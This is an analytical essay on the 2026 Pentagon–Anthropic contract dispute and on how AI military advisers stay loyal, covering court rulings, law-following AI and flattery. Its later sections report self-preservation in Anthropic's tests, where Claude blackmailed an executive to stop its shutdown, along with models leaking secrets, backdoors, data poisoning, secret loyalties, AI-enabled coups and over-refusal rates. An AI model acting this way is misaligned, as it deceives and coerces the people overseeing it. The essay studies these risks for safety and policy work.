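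On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

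Lawyers for Anthropic later pointed to the tension between these threats, and the California judge agreed that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. That conclusion seems hasty, because a government that relies heavily on a product has more reason to worry about a maker it distrusts. But the threat to force the company to supply its product does fit badly with a fear of sabotage, since compulsion would give the company a stronger motive to tamper with it.

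Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

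The formal papers followed on March 3, under two laws. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September.

#### Use during the war

The war on Iran began the day after Trump's order. According to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations there after the talks had collapsed. The Pentagon had six months to replace Claude, and removing it from Maven in the first days of a war might have been more dangerous than keeping it. Still, its continued use suggests that officials did not expect Anthropic to sabotage the copies they already had.

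Accounts of Claude's removal differ. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, describes the Pentagon cancelling its contracts and beginning to remove Claude after the March notice. But the government's lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. A preliminary injunction of March 26 had suspended one of the two designations, which may explain some of the delay.

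In an interview on November 20, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or "supply chain activities." If that is right, Claude no longer has its former role in Maven, though Michael gave no date for the change.

He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The California order describes a narrower dispute, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions and refused only to allow autonomous killing and mass surveillance.

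### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations separately because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in San Francisco on August 27. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it by two votes to one on September 25. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the second decision, sets out the majority's reasoning.

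| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, on the Pentagon's sensitive systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What must the supplier be able to do? | Act as an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is malice required? | Yes, the law covers covert hostile acts | No |
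| Did Claude pose such a risk? | The government had no evidence that it did | Yes, because Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered versions |
| Did Anthropic's public criticism cause the designation? | Yes, the government retaliated | No, the failed negotiations did |
| Should Anthropic have had a chance to answer first? | Yes | Urgency excused the lack of one |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

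The two courts' readings of the laws may both be correct, because "subvert" implies hostility in a way that "manipulate" may not, and the 2018 law doesn't require the supplier to be an adversary. But their findings about why Hegseth acted conflict, since he issued the two designations together over the same quarrel. A memo by Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. It also listed the restrictive terms, so the failed talks were clearly part of the cause. But the memo makes the majority's finding of "no causal connection" to the company's speech seem too strong.

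The majority's view of the technical risk would apply to every supplier of LLMs. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the Pentagon's distrust was what set Anthropic apart. Distrust can be a good reason to change suppliers. A building owner who trusts only one of two contractors with keys may reasonably take back the other's key. The law firm worries about how far the government could extend this principle, and asks whether a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a supply chain risk.

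Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic *did* meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would agree with the majority, so the summary is probably missing the word "not". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

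Lawfare accepts that Claude raised real concerns about a supplier's reliability, but argues that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

#### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance.

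Full courts rarely agree to requests for a rehearing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one may have a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the September ruling stands for now.

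The California victory is therefore of limited use to Anthropic's customers. A contractor whose agreement includes the 2018 law's restrictions may have to identify and report where it uses Claude in government work, and stop if the Pentagon tells it to.

### The argument for "any lawful use"

The government's case starts from the premise that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how a country fights. Anthropic accepts this premise. In his public refusal, Amodei acknowledged that military decisions belong to the department and not to private companies.

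The disagreement begins with the next premise, that a supplier who forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Anthropic can answer that refusing to sell for a purpose leaves the state free to pursue it in another way. A shipyard that won't build submarines hasn't decided whether the navy will have any. This answer is weaker if no other supplier can meet the need, but Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

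His charge is stronger in light of a meeting on December 4, 2025. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him there that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. If drones were approaching a base and the officer in charge had ninety seconds to respond, having to call first would give the company a veto in practice, whatever it intended. Anthropic could not have enforced that veto technically, because Claude Gov would have kept running whether or not the officer called. The rule would have constrained only an officer who was careful to follow the contract, and he might have lost the base while waiting for permission.

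The government also argues that a model that may refuse is unreliable in war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said of Claude: "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the related point that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. That seems right, if incomplete. Military planners cannot verify a company's intentions for the next five years, so they have to consider what it could do.

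However, an "any lawful use" clause does little to solve this problem, because it changes what the contract allows but not how the model behaves. A model trained to avoid questions about poisons will still avoid them after the contract is signed. Claude Gov might also have carried out a task that its contract prohibited. The Pentagon has to test a model on its intended work to find out whether it refuses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon already did this before approving each new version of Claude.

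Even if every premise holds, the most natural conclusion is that the Pentagon should buy from another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. The government raised the reasonable concern that an ordinary change of supplier would not address the risk from Claude inside subcontractors' products. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this risk in his memo and that existing rules appeared to cover it. The government conceded that the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no basis in law.

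### The argument for letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic's first premise is that it knows what its model can't do. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its limits on its understanding of how Claude behaves and fails, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. An error rate that wastes time in office work can cause a weapon that picks its own targets to kill people before anyone has checked the model's output.

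The Pentagon can reply that Anthropic may know the model without knowing the operation. The Pentagon tests Claude with prompts that resemble real missions, and Anthropic can't see how the model performs in use, so each side has evidence that the other lacks.

The argument from reliability would also stop supporting a refusal if a later model misidentified fewer targets than trained soldiers did. Anthropic gave another reason that would still apply: dropping the limits would betray the purpose for which its founders created the company. That reason is about values, and an officer might fairly ask why a company's values should count for more than those of Congress.

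The second premise, that a private company may decline work, is much less controversial. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. The main exception is legal compulsion, which Hegseth threatened but did not use.

The third premise is that lawful uses can still do serious harm. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address." In a hypothetical case, an agency lawfully holds travel, purchase and location records on 300 million people. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each person's records would need 50 million hours, or about 25,000 years of full-time work, so the agency examines only the few people it has reason to suspect. If an AI agent could read all the records in a week, the agency could profile everyone without breaking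 any rule. The shortage of analysts had protected most people's privacy, so legislators had not needed to prohibit such profiling.

One argument for having Congress change the law is that voters can remove their representatives but not a company's board. A company can also change its terms at any time. Anthropic had already loosened its own terms for national security customers, and it offered to loosen them further. But legislation takes time, and until it passes, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit on such a programme. That refusal works only if other suppliers refuse too.

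### OpenAI and the other suppliers

Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the Pentagon's other vendors had raised Anthropic's concerns or would ever have a veto. His January order applies to every contract for AI services, so new agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI should contain the same clause. Those companies have probably accepted broader terms than Anthropic would, though their agreements may not all be identical.

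OpenAI's case is less clear. It announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and the deal reportedly included a "safety layer." Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His view isn't conclusive, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

A safety layer could give OpenAI more or less control than Anthropic had. If the layer is software that checks each request and OpenAI runs it, OpenAI could block a use that Anthropic could only prohibit by contract. If the Pentagon runs the layer and can switch it off, it gives OpenAI almost no control. A comparison of suppliers' terms therefore has to cover who operates the software as well as what the contract prohibits.

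Companies may also find it hard to keep such promises to the state if their employees object, as Google's did over Project Maven. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Engineers can leave rather than build the next version, even when an "any lawful use" clause binds their company.

### Depending less on one supplier

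The simplest way to reduce this dependence is to use several suppliers, so that a headquarters can move its work to another if one withdraws. Most of the work must be done in advance, because a reserve supplier is useful only if it already has clearance and the staff has tested its model. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, while the Pentagon allowed six months for replacing Claude.

Switching also takes work inside each headquarters, since different models answer the same prompt differently. Suppose a staff uses one model for 40 tasks, and checking a replacement takes three working days per task. The checks would take one person 120 working days, or a team of four six weeks. The staff would have to repeat some of these checks whenever either supplier issued a new version. Having several suppliers doesn't help if they all refuse the same use.

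An open-weight model gives the state more independence. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can keep a copy and run it. The state could retrain the model to stop it refusing military questions, and no company could take the copy away.

But the Pentagon already had something close to this with Claude Gov, which Anthropic couldn't switch off. An open-weight model would mainly add the right to keep and modify the model for as long as the licence allows. The state would have to maintain and test it itself, and someone else would still have chosen the original training data. An enemy could also download the same model and practise deceiving it, unless the state's changes had made it behave very differently.

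The state would control that choice only if it trained its own model, which would be very expensive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is more than 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon agreement. Not all of the money will go into training models, but it gives some idea of what a government laboratory would be competing with. If the laboratory fell behind, commanders would have to choose between the state's own adviser and a better one owned by a company.

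A state-built model would remove the supplier's power to set terms or withdraw, but it could still refuse a request or fail in ways its makers didn't expect. Someone inside the laboratory could also secretly tamper with it. A smaller state-owned model might be more practical for work that has to continue if every supplier withdraws, such as translating intercepted messages or drafting routine orders. The headquarters could then buy stronger models for harder questions and accept that it might lose them.

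## Loyalty to a commander, an office or the law

A state that built and owned its AI adviser would still have to decide whom the adviser should serve. The choice usually makes no difference, because the officer using the adviser, his general, the government and the law all allow the same thing. It matters when the officer asks for something his superiors have forbidden, or when his superiors order something illegal. Armed forces have long faced the same question about human officers.

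### What an officer owes

American officers and enlisted members both swear to defend the Constitution, but only enlisted members also promise to obey orders. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn (2021), in an article that the National Defense University gives its students, explain that officers must refuse illegal orders and obey legal ones, including those they think unwise or immoral. Elected leaders have a "right to be wrong," because voters chose them and can remove them.

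An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, meaning that any ordinary soldier would recognise it as a crime. When an order's legality is doubtful, officers consult military and government lawyers. A loyal officer also has more than one principal, because Congress can require a general to give his personal opinion even when he disagrees with the president.

In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) explains civilian control as a relationship between a principal, the elected government, and an agent, the military. The agent is "working" when it does what the principal wants and "shirking" when it doesn't. According to *Agency Theory*, a review of the book, a general who energetically pursues the wrong goal is shirking too. He can also shirk by slanting his advice, for example by claiming that a proposed intervention he dislikes needs 200,000 soldiers when 50,000 would do.

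Feaver thinks an agent's behaviour depends on how closely its preferences match the principal's, and on whether it expects the principal to discover and punish shirking. The table shows how his mechanisms might apply to software.

| Mechanism | For an officer | For an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | Rules of engagement and civilian control of plans | Restricted access to data and other software |
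| Selection | Promotion boards judge a career | Testers can try thousands of requests |
| Outside alarms | Journalists, think tanks, rival services | Users, outside auditors, a rival supplier's model |
| Inspections | Hearings, audits and reports | Logs of every request, if somebody reads them |
| Incentives | More autonomy for good conduct | No clear equivalent |
| Punishment | Dismissal, loss of rank, prison | Reaches only the people responsible for the software |
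| Shared values | Honour and service culture | Dispositions that come from training |

Of the methods for controlling human officers, monitoring carries over best to AI advisers. *Civilian Rumsfeld*, from the Ashbrook Center, explains that in Feaver's theory, principals monitor less intrusively when monitoring costs more. Software can record every request at almost no cost, so a government could watch an AI adviser more closely than it ever watched a general, although someone would still have to read the records. Selection may also work better, because testers can put a model through a thousand simulated coups before they approve it, which a promotion board can't do with a colonel. They might still miss a secret loyalty or a model that behaves differently during tests.

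Punishment hardly carries over from officers to AI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system. Developers can retrain one that breaks a rule, but this is closer to a repair than to the threat of prison. Governments don't always punish officers either. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examine the insubordination of Douglas MacArthur and Colin Powell. President Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell kept his post after undermining President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

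Replacing a person with software may also leave a victim with nobody to sue. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine. In this example, the prisoner can sue the human warden, but he would have no legal remedy if an AI warden deceived the staff in the same way.

Punishment can't keep an AI adviser loyal, so more depends on shared values, which the adviser must get from training. *Principled Agents* (2017) argues that each American armed service interprets unclear policy through its own culture. Models from different suppliers may likewise interpret the same unclear order differently. Copies of one model will probably share the same blind spot, without the variation in character found among officers of a single service.

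### AI openly loyal to one leader

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI serving a single leader could remove an old check on tyranny. They reason that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, but that advanced AI could replace those others and developers could make it obey one person. A leader could then take power without having to persuade anyone. The AI's loyalty in this argument is open, so everybody may know that it puts the leader first.

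History supports the first premise, with the qualification that a small part of the army can carry out a coup if the rest stays in its barracks. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds once soldiers believe it already has. The plotters capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on nobody contradicting them. Governing afterwards takes wider cooperation. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who gave up power after discontent spread through the country.

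The second premise is the most speculative. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategic planning and cyberattack, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Its report describes these abilities as far beyond the AI of April 2025. AI has improved quickly since then, but armies still depend on human soldiers.

Staff work is easier to replace, as the XVIII Airborne Corps's small targeting cell suggests. Suppose each member of a staff has a 1 percent chance of exposing an illegal plan. Among 2,000 people, somebody would almost certainly expose it, but among 20 the chance is only 18 percent. This assumes that people decide independently, but Singh's account suggests that they watch one another, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, software could weaken this check long before robots replace any soldiers.

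On the third premise, developers can already train models to favour one source of instructions, though not with perfect reliability. Forethought doesn't expect them to put a leader above the law by default, because government systems would face scrutiny. It worries more about a head of state who uses his lawful position as commander in chief to demand obedient systems, especially in a war that leaves little time for argument. In one of its scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. Davidson thinks current American law might even permit robots that simply follow the president's instructions. The main obstacle is therefore probably political opposition, which a popular leader might overcome.

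Even if all three premises hold, other checks such as courts, legislatures and regional governments would remain, but they would be much weaker if nobody with weapons would enforce their decisions. Human soldiers carried out the coups of the past, so keeping people in an army does not guarantee that it will refuse to take part in one. Losing human soldiers as a check would matter most in countries like the United States, where, according to Davidson, military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too.

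#### An adviser without troops

A leader who plans a coup with an AI adviser still needs soldiers to carry it out, and they can refuse. But the adviser can replace people whose reluctance would have slowed the leader down earlier, such as a planner who asks what the troops are for or a lawyer who won't approve the order. Forethought also expects AI to help leaders find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. This would matter most if their opponents had no comparable AI. With equally capable models, the courts, parliament and the press could look for the same weaknesses and prepare for them.

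An adviser becomes much more dangerous if it can also transmit orders. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American president in 2032 who tells an AI adviser to have her election rival killed. The adviser passes the order to a team of military AI agents, which hack the rival's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have had a legal duty to refuse the order, but no soldier sees it. If the adviser could only draft the order, the president would have to send it herself or find someone else to send it.

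### Three designs and one request for troops

Developers could design an adviser to obey whoever is using it. They could instead have it obey an office, so that it helps each user only within the authority of his post. Or they could have it serve its user but refuse to help break the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues favour the last design, which they call law-following AI. They contrast it with an "AI henchman," which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. A drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped behaves the same way. A law-following system would refuse to commit a crime even if nobody could ever discover it.

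One legal difficulty is that the law places duties on persons, and an AI system isn't one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI to follow the law with telling cows to do so. He and his colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors," which would have duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing legal parallels, including one in Spain. Even before such a reform, developers could train an adviser to refuse to do anything that would be illegal for a person in the same position.

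A hypothetical case shows how the designs differ. In a republic, the president may send troops into a city only if its governor asks, and soldiers may never enter a building where officials are counting votes. The president is 4,000 votes behind, and three cities are holding recounts. A colonel in the defence ministry asks the AI adviser for a plan to put 6,000 soldiers in and around the counting halls by dawn.

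An AI adviser that obeys its user will draft a colonel's plan, with units, routes and timings, whether the colonel is acting on the minister's orders or plotting with a few friends. Obeying the user can therefore weaken both the government's control over its officers and the protection of the law.

If the adviser obeys the office, it checks the colonel's authority and finds that only the minister can order troops into a city. It asks for the minister's approval, which stops a plot by the colonel. If the minister approves, the result depends on what the designers mean by authority. If they mean rank, the adviser draws up a plan to send soldiers into the counting halls. If they mean legal authority, it refuses, and the design is almost the same as law-following AI.

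Obeying the office also requires knowing who holds it. Suppose the electoral commission declares the challenger the winner, the president rejects the result, and his term ends at noon. Both then claim to be commander in chief. The adviser can't obey either of them without taking a side.

The law-following adviser cites the ban and refuses to put soldiers in the halls. It then asks whether any governor has requested troops. One has, because a crowd is threatening a hospital, so the adviser plans for 400 soldiers to protect the hospital and stay away from the count.

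The colonel can still have officers draft the rest of the plan by hand. If this takes ten officers all night, ten more people will learn what the plan is for, and any of them could object or warn somebody. The refusal works mainly by bringing back the people the software had replaced, so it loses much of its value if the ministry no longer has ten officers who can plan without the software.

Refusing when in doubt is not a safe rule, because refusing can also help the wrong side. Suppose the challenger has lawfully taken office, and a governor asks her for troops to stop armed supporters of the old president from storming a counting hall. An adviser that refuses every request involving soldiers and elections would help the attackers. Davidson says that a coup could succeed with 10 percent of military AI systems if the other 90 percent did nothing.

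### Objections to refusal

In a real dispute the law may be less clear. The president's lawyers might argue that the ban covers voting but not recounts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI system could predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribed judges or a pardon. But they acknowledge that many rules for the executive branch never come before a court. American presidents can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, so a law requiring the branch's AI systems to refuse certain orders might conflict with that power. A single judge who could change how every government AI system interpreted the law would also have too much power, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving such cases to panels of randomly chosen judges.

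Mistaken refusals would be common unless the system was very accurate. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, which refused 85 to 99 percent of prohibited requests but answered only 71 to 85 percent of permitted ones. If a ministry made 1,000 requests, ten of them unlawful, a model at the better end of both ranges would refuse nearly all ten, along with about 150 lawful ones. Newer models may do much better, and the tests probably included more borderline requests than a ministry would make. But even at a low error rate, mistaken refusals would outnumber correct ones if unlawful requests were rare enough, and officers might come to treat every refusal as a fault.

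A better approach would be for AI advisers to follow the rule for human officers, refusing manifestly unlawful requests and referring doubtful ones to a lawyer. People would still do most of the legal interpretation, though the work would be slower.

Missing facts are harder to handle. The colonel could claim that all three governors had telephoned to ask for troops, or he could call the plan an exercise and ask only how to transport 6,000 people to three addresses. Neither request is obviously unlawful. A human planner might recognise the addresses from the news. An adviser could too if it had access to the news and the colonel's earlier requests, but a clever user would avoid this by dividing the work among several officers.

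People could also die while officers wait for a governor's request if a city floods at night and nobody can reach him. An officer might send boats and defend his decision later. An AI adviser's refusal would do less harm than a robot's, because officers could still send the boats without its plan. The government could add an emergency override, but a president could then declare an emergency to get his soldiers into the counting halls.

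The remaining objection is that developers would be interpreting the law for the state. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan prefer law to a company's own values because it comes from a democratic process. But someone has to decide which laws the model must follow, which examples to train it on, and how certain it should be before it refuses. If a developer made those choices, its reading of the election ban could apply in every headquarters that used the model. The Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto would apply here too.

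O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund only those government AI agents that pass a specified test of law-following. Elected representatives would then make the main choices, though engineers would still have to turn a general requirement into thousands of training examples. Many details remain unsettled. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which records discussions among more than forty scholars, is not meant to present a consensus.

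### Why loyal advice has to be candid

An adviser can obey every order and every law and still serve a commander badly by telling him what he wants to hear. Feaver and Kohn treat candour as part of an officer's duty. Before a decision, he must tell his superiors in private what they need to know, even if they won't like it. Once they decide, he must carry out the decision if it is lawful. Feaver and Kohn also warn officers not to hide options to force a choice. Leaders are entitled to see a workable version of the option they prefer, along with its problems.

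A flattering AI adviser slants its advice towards what the commander prefers. This is harder to catch than a general slanting advice towards his own preference, for example by exaggerating the number of soldiers he needs, because the AI's advice pleases the person who should be checking it.

Developers can train an LLM to flatter people without intending to. Human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Another program learns to predict their choices, and the developer uses its scores to adjust the model. Suppose that in 100 pairs, one answer agrees with the rater's mistaken belief and the other corrects it. If raters choose agreement 60 times and correction 40 times, agreement will usually score higher. A model that can't tell when raters would prefer correction gets its best average score by always agreeing, so a modest preference among raters can become a strong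 tendency in the model.

A commander could become overconfident as a result, like the chatbot users in the Princeton study. A headquarters could measure flattery in its own adviser by giving it the same problems twice and changing only the general's stated opinion. Suppose the adviser is given 200 invented river crossings, and recommends crossing 150 times when the general favours it and 40 times when he opposes it. Its recommendation would then depend on his stated opinion in at least 110 of the 200 cases, or 55 percent. The general could reduce the flattery by having a staff officer who doesn't know his opinion consult the adviser.

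An adviser with a strong habit of agreeing with its user could also fail to follow a rule against unlawful requests. Suppose the minister in the election case tells the adviser that a recount isn't really a count, so the ban doesn't apply, and asks whether it agrees. The adviser might accept this and draft the plan, even though nobody had changed its instructions. Testers could check for this by asking the same legal question once as the president's lawyer and once as the challenger's. If the adviser agrees with both, its refusals will depend on who is asking.

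## Hidden loyalties and aims nobody intended

Flattery depends on who is asking. Other faults in an adviser can appear whoever is asking, but only when the subject is a particular country or person, or when the model has a chance to bring about a particular result.

Suppose an AI model writes a headquarters' morning intelligence summary, and for three months it has left out reports that a neutral country's cargo ships are carrying missile parts to the enemy. Someone may have trained the model to protect that country. The model may instead have learned from thousands of news articles in which the country's ships carry only grain. Or the developer may have rewarded summaries that analysts found clear, and the model learned to drop unconfirmed reports because they made the summaries less clear.

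The commander gets the same incomplete summary in each case, but the right response depends on the cause. If someone planted the fault, investigators have to look for the culprit and distrust everything the model wrote about that country. If the fault came from the news articles, better data may be enough to fix it. If the reward caused it, the model has probably dropped unconfirmed reports on other subjects too.

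### A loyalty that somebody planted

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive of the company that built the model. Secrecy distinguishes such a model from one with declared limits, like those in Anthropic's contract, and from one that openly obeys a single leader, as in Forethought's coup argument.

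Such a loyalty arises when someone tampers with the model's training data or training process. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares who might do this. An employee of the developer already has access to the training systems and knows how they work. A foreign intelligence service can break into the developer's network, recruit such an employee or compromise a supplier. A terrorist group would probably have to contaminate public text and hope the developer collected it.

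The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that a secretly loyal model could be "blind" to intelligence that incriminates the actor it favours. Such a model could also understate a threat by calling an attack possible when the evidence makes it likely, or rank a plan first because it spares the favoured country's port. Each of these could look like an ordinary judgment call.

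An accuracy test can easily miss this. A test of 1,000 reports might include five about the cargo ships. A model that drops those five and handles the rest perfectly scores 99.5 percent, which is better than a sound model that drops ten reports at random.

Researchers have shown that planted behaviour can survive attempts to remove it. In a 2024 experiment that the Foundation for American Innovation recounts, models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Simple attempts to train this behaviour away only led the models to hide their reasoning.

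Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much contaminated text an attacker would need to plant a behaviour in a model. They trained 72 models of different sizes from scratch. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. One hundred documents weren't enough. The planted behaviour was crude, with the models producing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. In a related experiment, the phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

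Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied behaviour closer to slanted advice. They trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in no more than 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians. Instilling this loyalty took about 60,000 examples, whereas a model learned a fixed response to a fixed phrase from fewer than 1,000. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to plant a subtle loyalty in a military adviser.

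There is no public case of an AI military adviser with a secret loyalty. IAPS judged that models could not yet scheme for an attacker across many situations without a trigger, though they might soon be able to. In the nearest real incident it describes, a security researcher in 2025 contaminated public code that DeepSeek R1 learned from, which let users get around the model's safety limits. Anyone could exploit that weakness, and it did not make the model loyal to anybody.

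### A bias from the training data

A model can favour a country without anyone intending it. Its training text covers some countries and wars more than others, often from one side. If most of the text about a neighbour describes peaceful trade, the model may rate that neighbour's troop movements as less threatening than the same movements by a traditional rival. This bias may explain part of the gap that Jensen and colleagues found between the advice for North Korea and the advice for the United States.

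IAPS considers a deliberately planted political bias the least worrying kind of subversion, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. Easy detection is plausible for a model that praises a ruling party, but less so for one that slightly underrates the party's navy, whether or not anybody planted the bias.

Accuracy tests can miss a bias that a model has absorbed because the people who write the correct answers may share it. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes how Israel's intelligence service misread reports of Egyptian and Syrian war preparations in 1973. The service assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. A model trained on the service's reports would have learned the same assumptions, and it would have scored well on a test marked by the same analysts until the attack came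 on October 6.

An absorbed bias can look exactly like a planted loyalty. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 was looking up the stated views of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, before it answered some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the company called this unintended and said it had emerged from the model's knowledge of who made it. That may well be true, but an outsider who saw only the answers could not have told whether the behavior was planted. If such a model advised a military headquarters, its supplier's owner could influence its advice on a war just by giving an interview about the war.

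### Aims that nobody chose

A model has an aim, as the term is used here, if its outputs consistently push towards some result, even if it has nothing like a wish. Developers reward what they can measure, and more than one disposition can earn the same reward. If they reward plans that commanders adopt, the model may become good at planning, or it may become good at getting plans adopted. Both dispositions usually produce the same behaviour, but when a plan has a serious flaw, a model of the second kind can improve the plan's chances of adoption by mentioning the flaw deep in the document, where the commander may miss it.

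This differs from flattery because the model would push its plan even on a commander who at first preferred another. Ordinary tests may miss it because every statement in the plan can be true. If the testers also score plans by how many officers would adopt them, they will reward the fault.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe a harmless behaviour that training produced by accident. They had deliberately planted various behaviours in dozens of models, but noticed that some models also wrote the user's next message after finishing an answer. This happened in a fifth of the transcripts they checked. The cause was a mistake in about 11 percent of one kind of training example, and correcting it reduced the fault in the worst model from 66.3 percent of answers to 0.6 percent. The fault was more a habit than an aim, and it was easy to find because anyone reading the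 transcript could see it.

Graves describes the best-known evidence of something more serious, which comes from tests Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. Most showed some tendency to blackmail, and in other scenarios some leaked confidential information.

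The researchers built these scenarios to create a conflict, so the results can't show how often a model would do this at work. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about laboratory tests generally. Outside the laboratory, AI agents exceeded their authority in several incidents in 2026.

Anthropic's recent explanation is that Claude had learned from decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off. If so, the model may have been completing a familiar story, which blurs the line between a bias and an aim. Such a model could still be dangerous in a military headquarters, because many stories also feature generals who ignore timid politicians, and the model might follow one of them in a crisis that resembles it.

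Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate "near zero." Better training may explain this, or later models may recognise the scenario because it has become famous, which would make the result much less reassuring.

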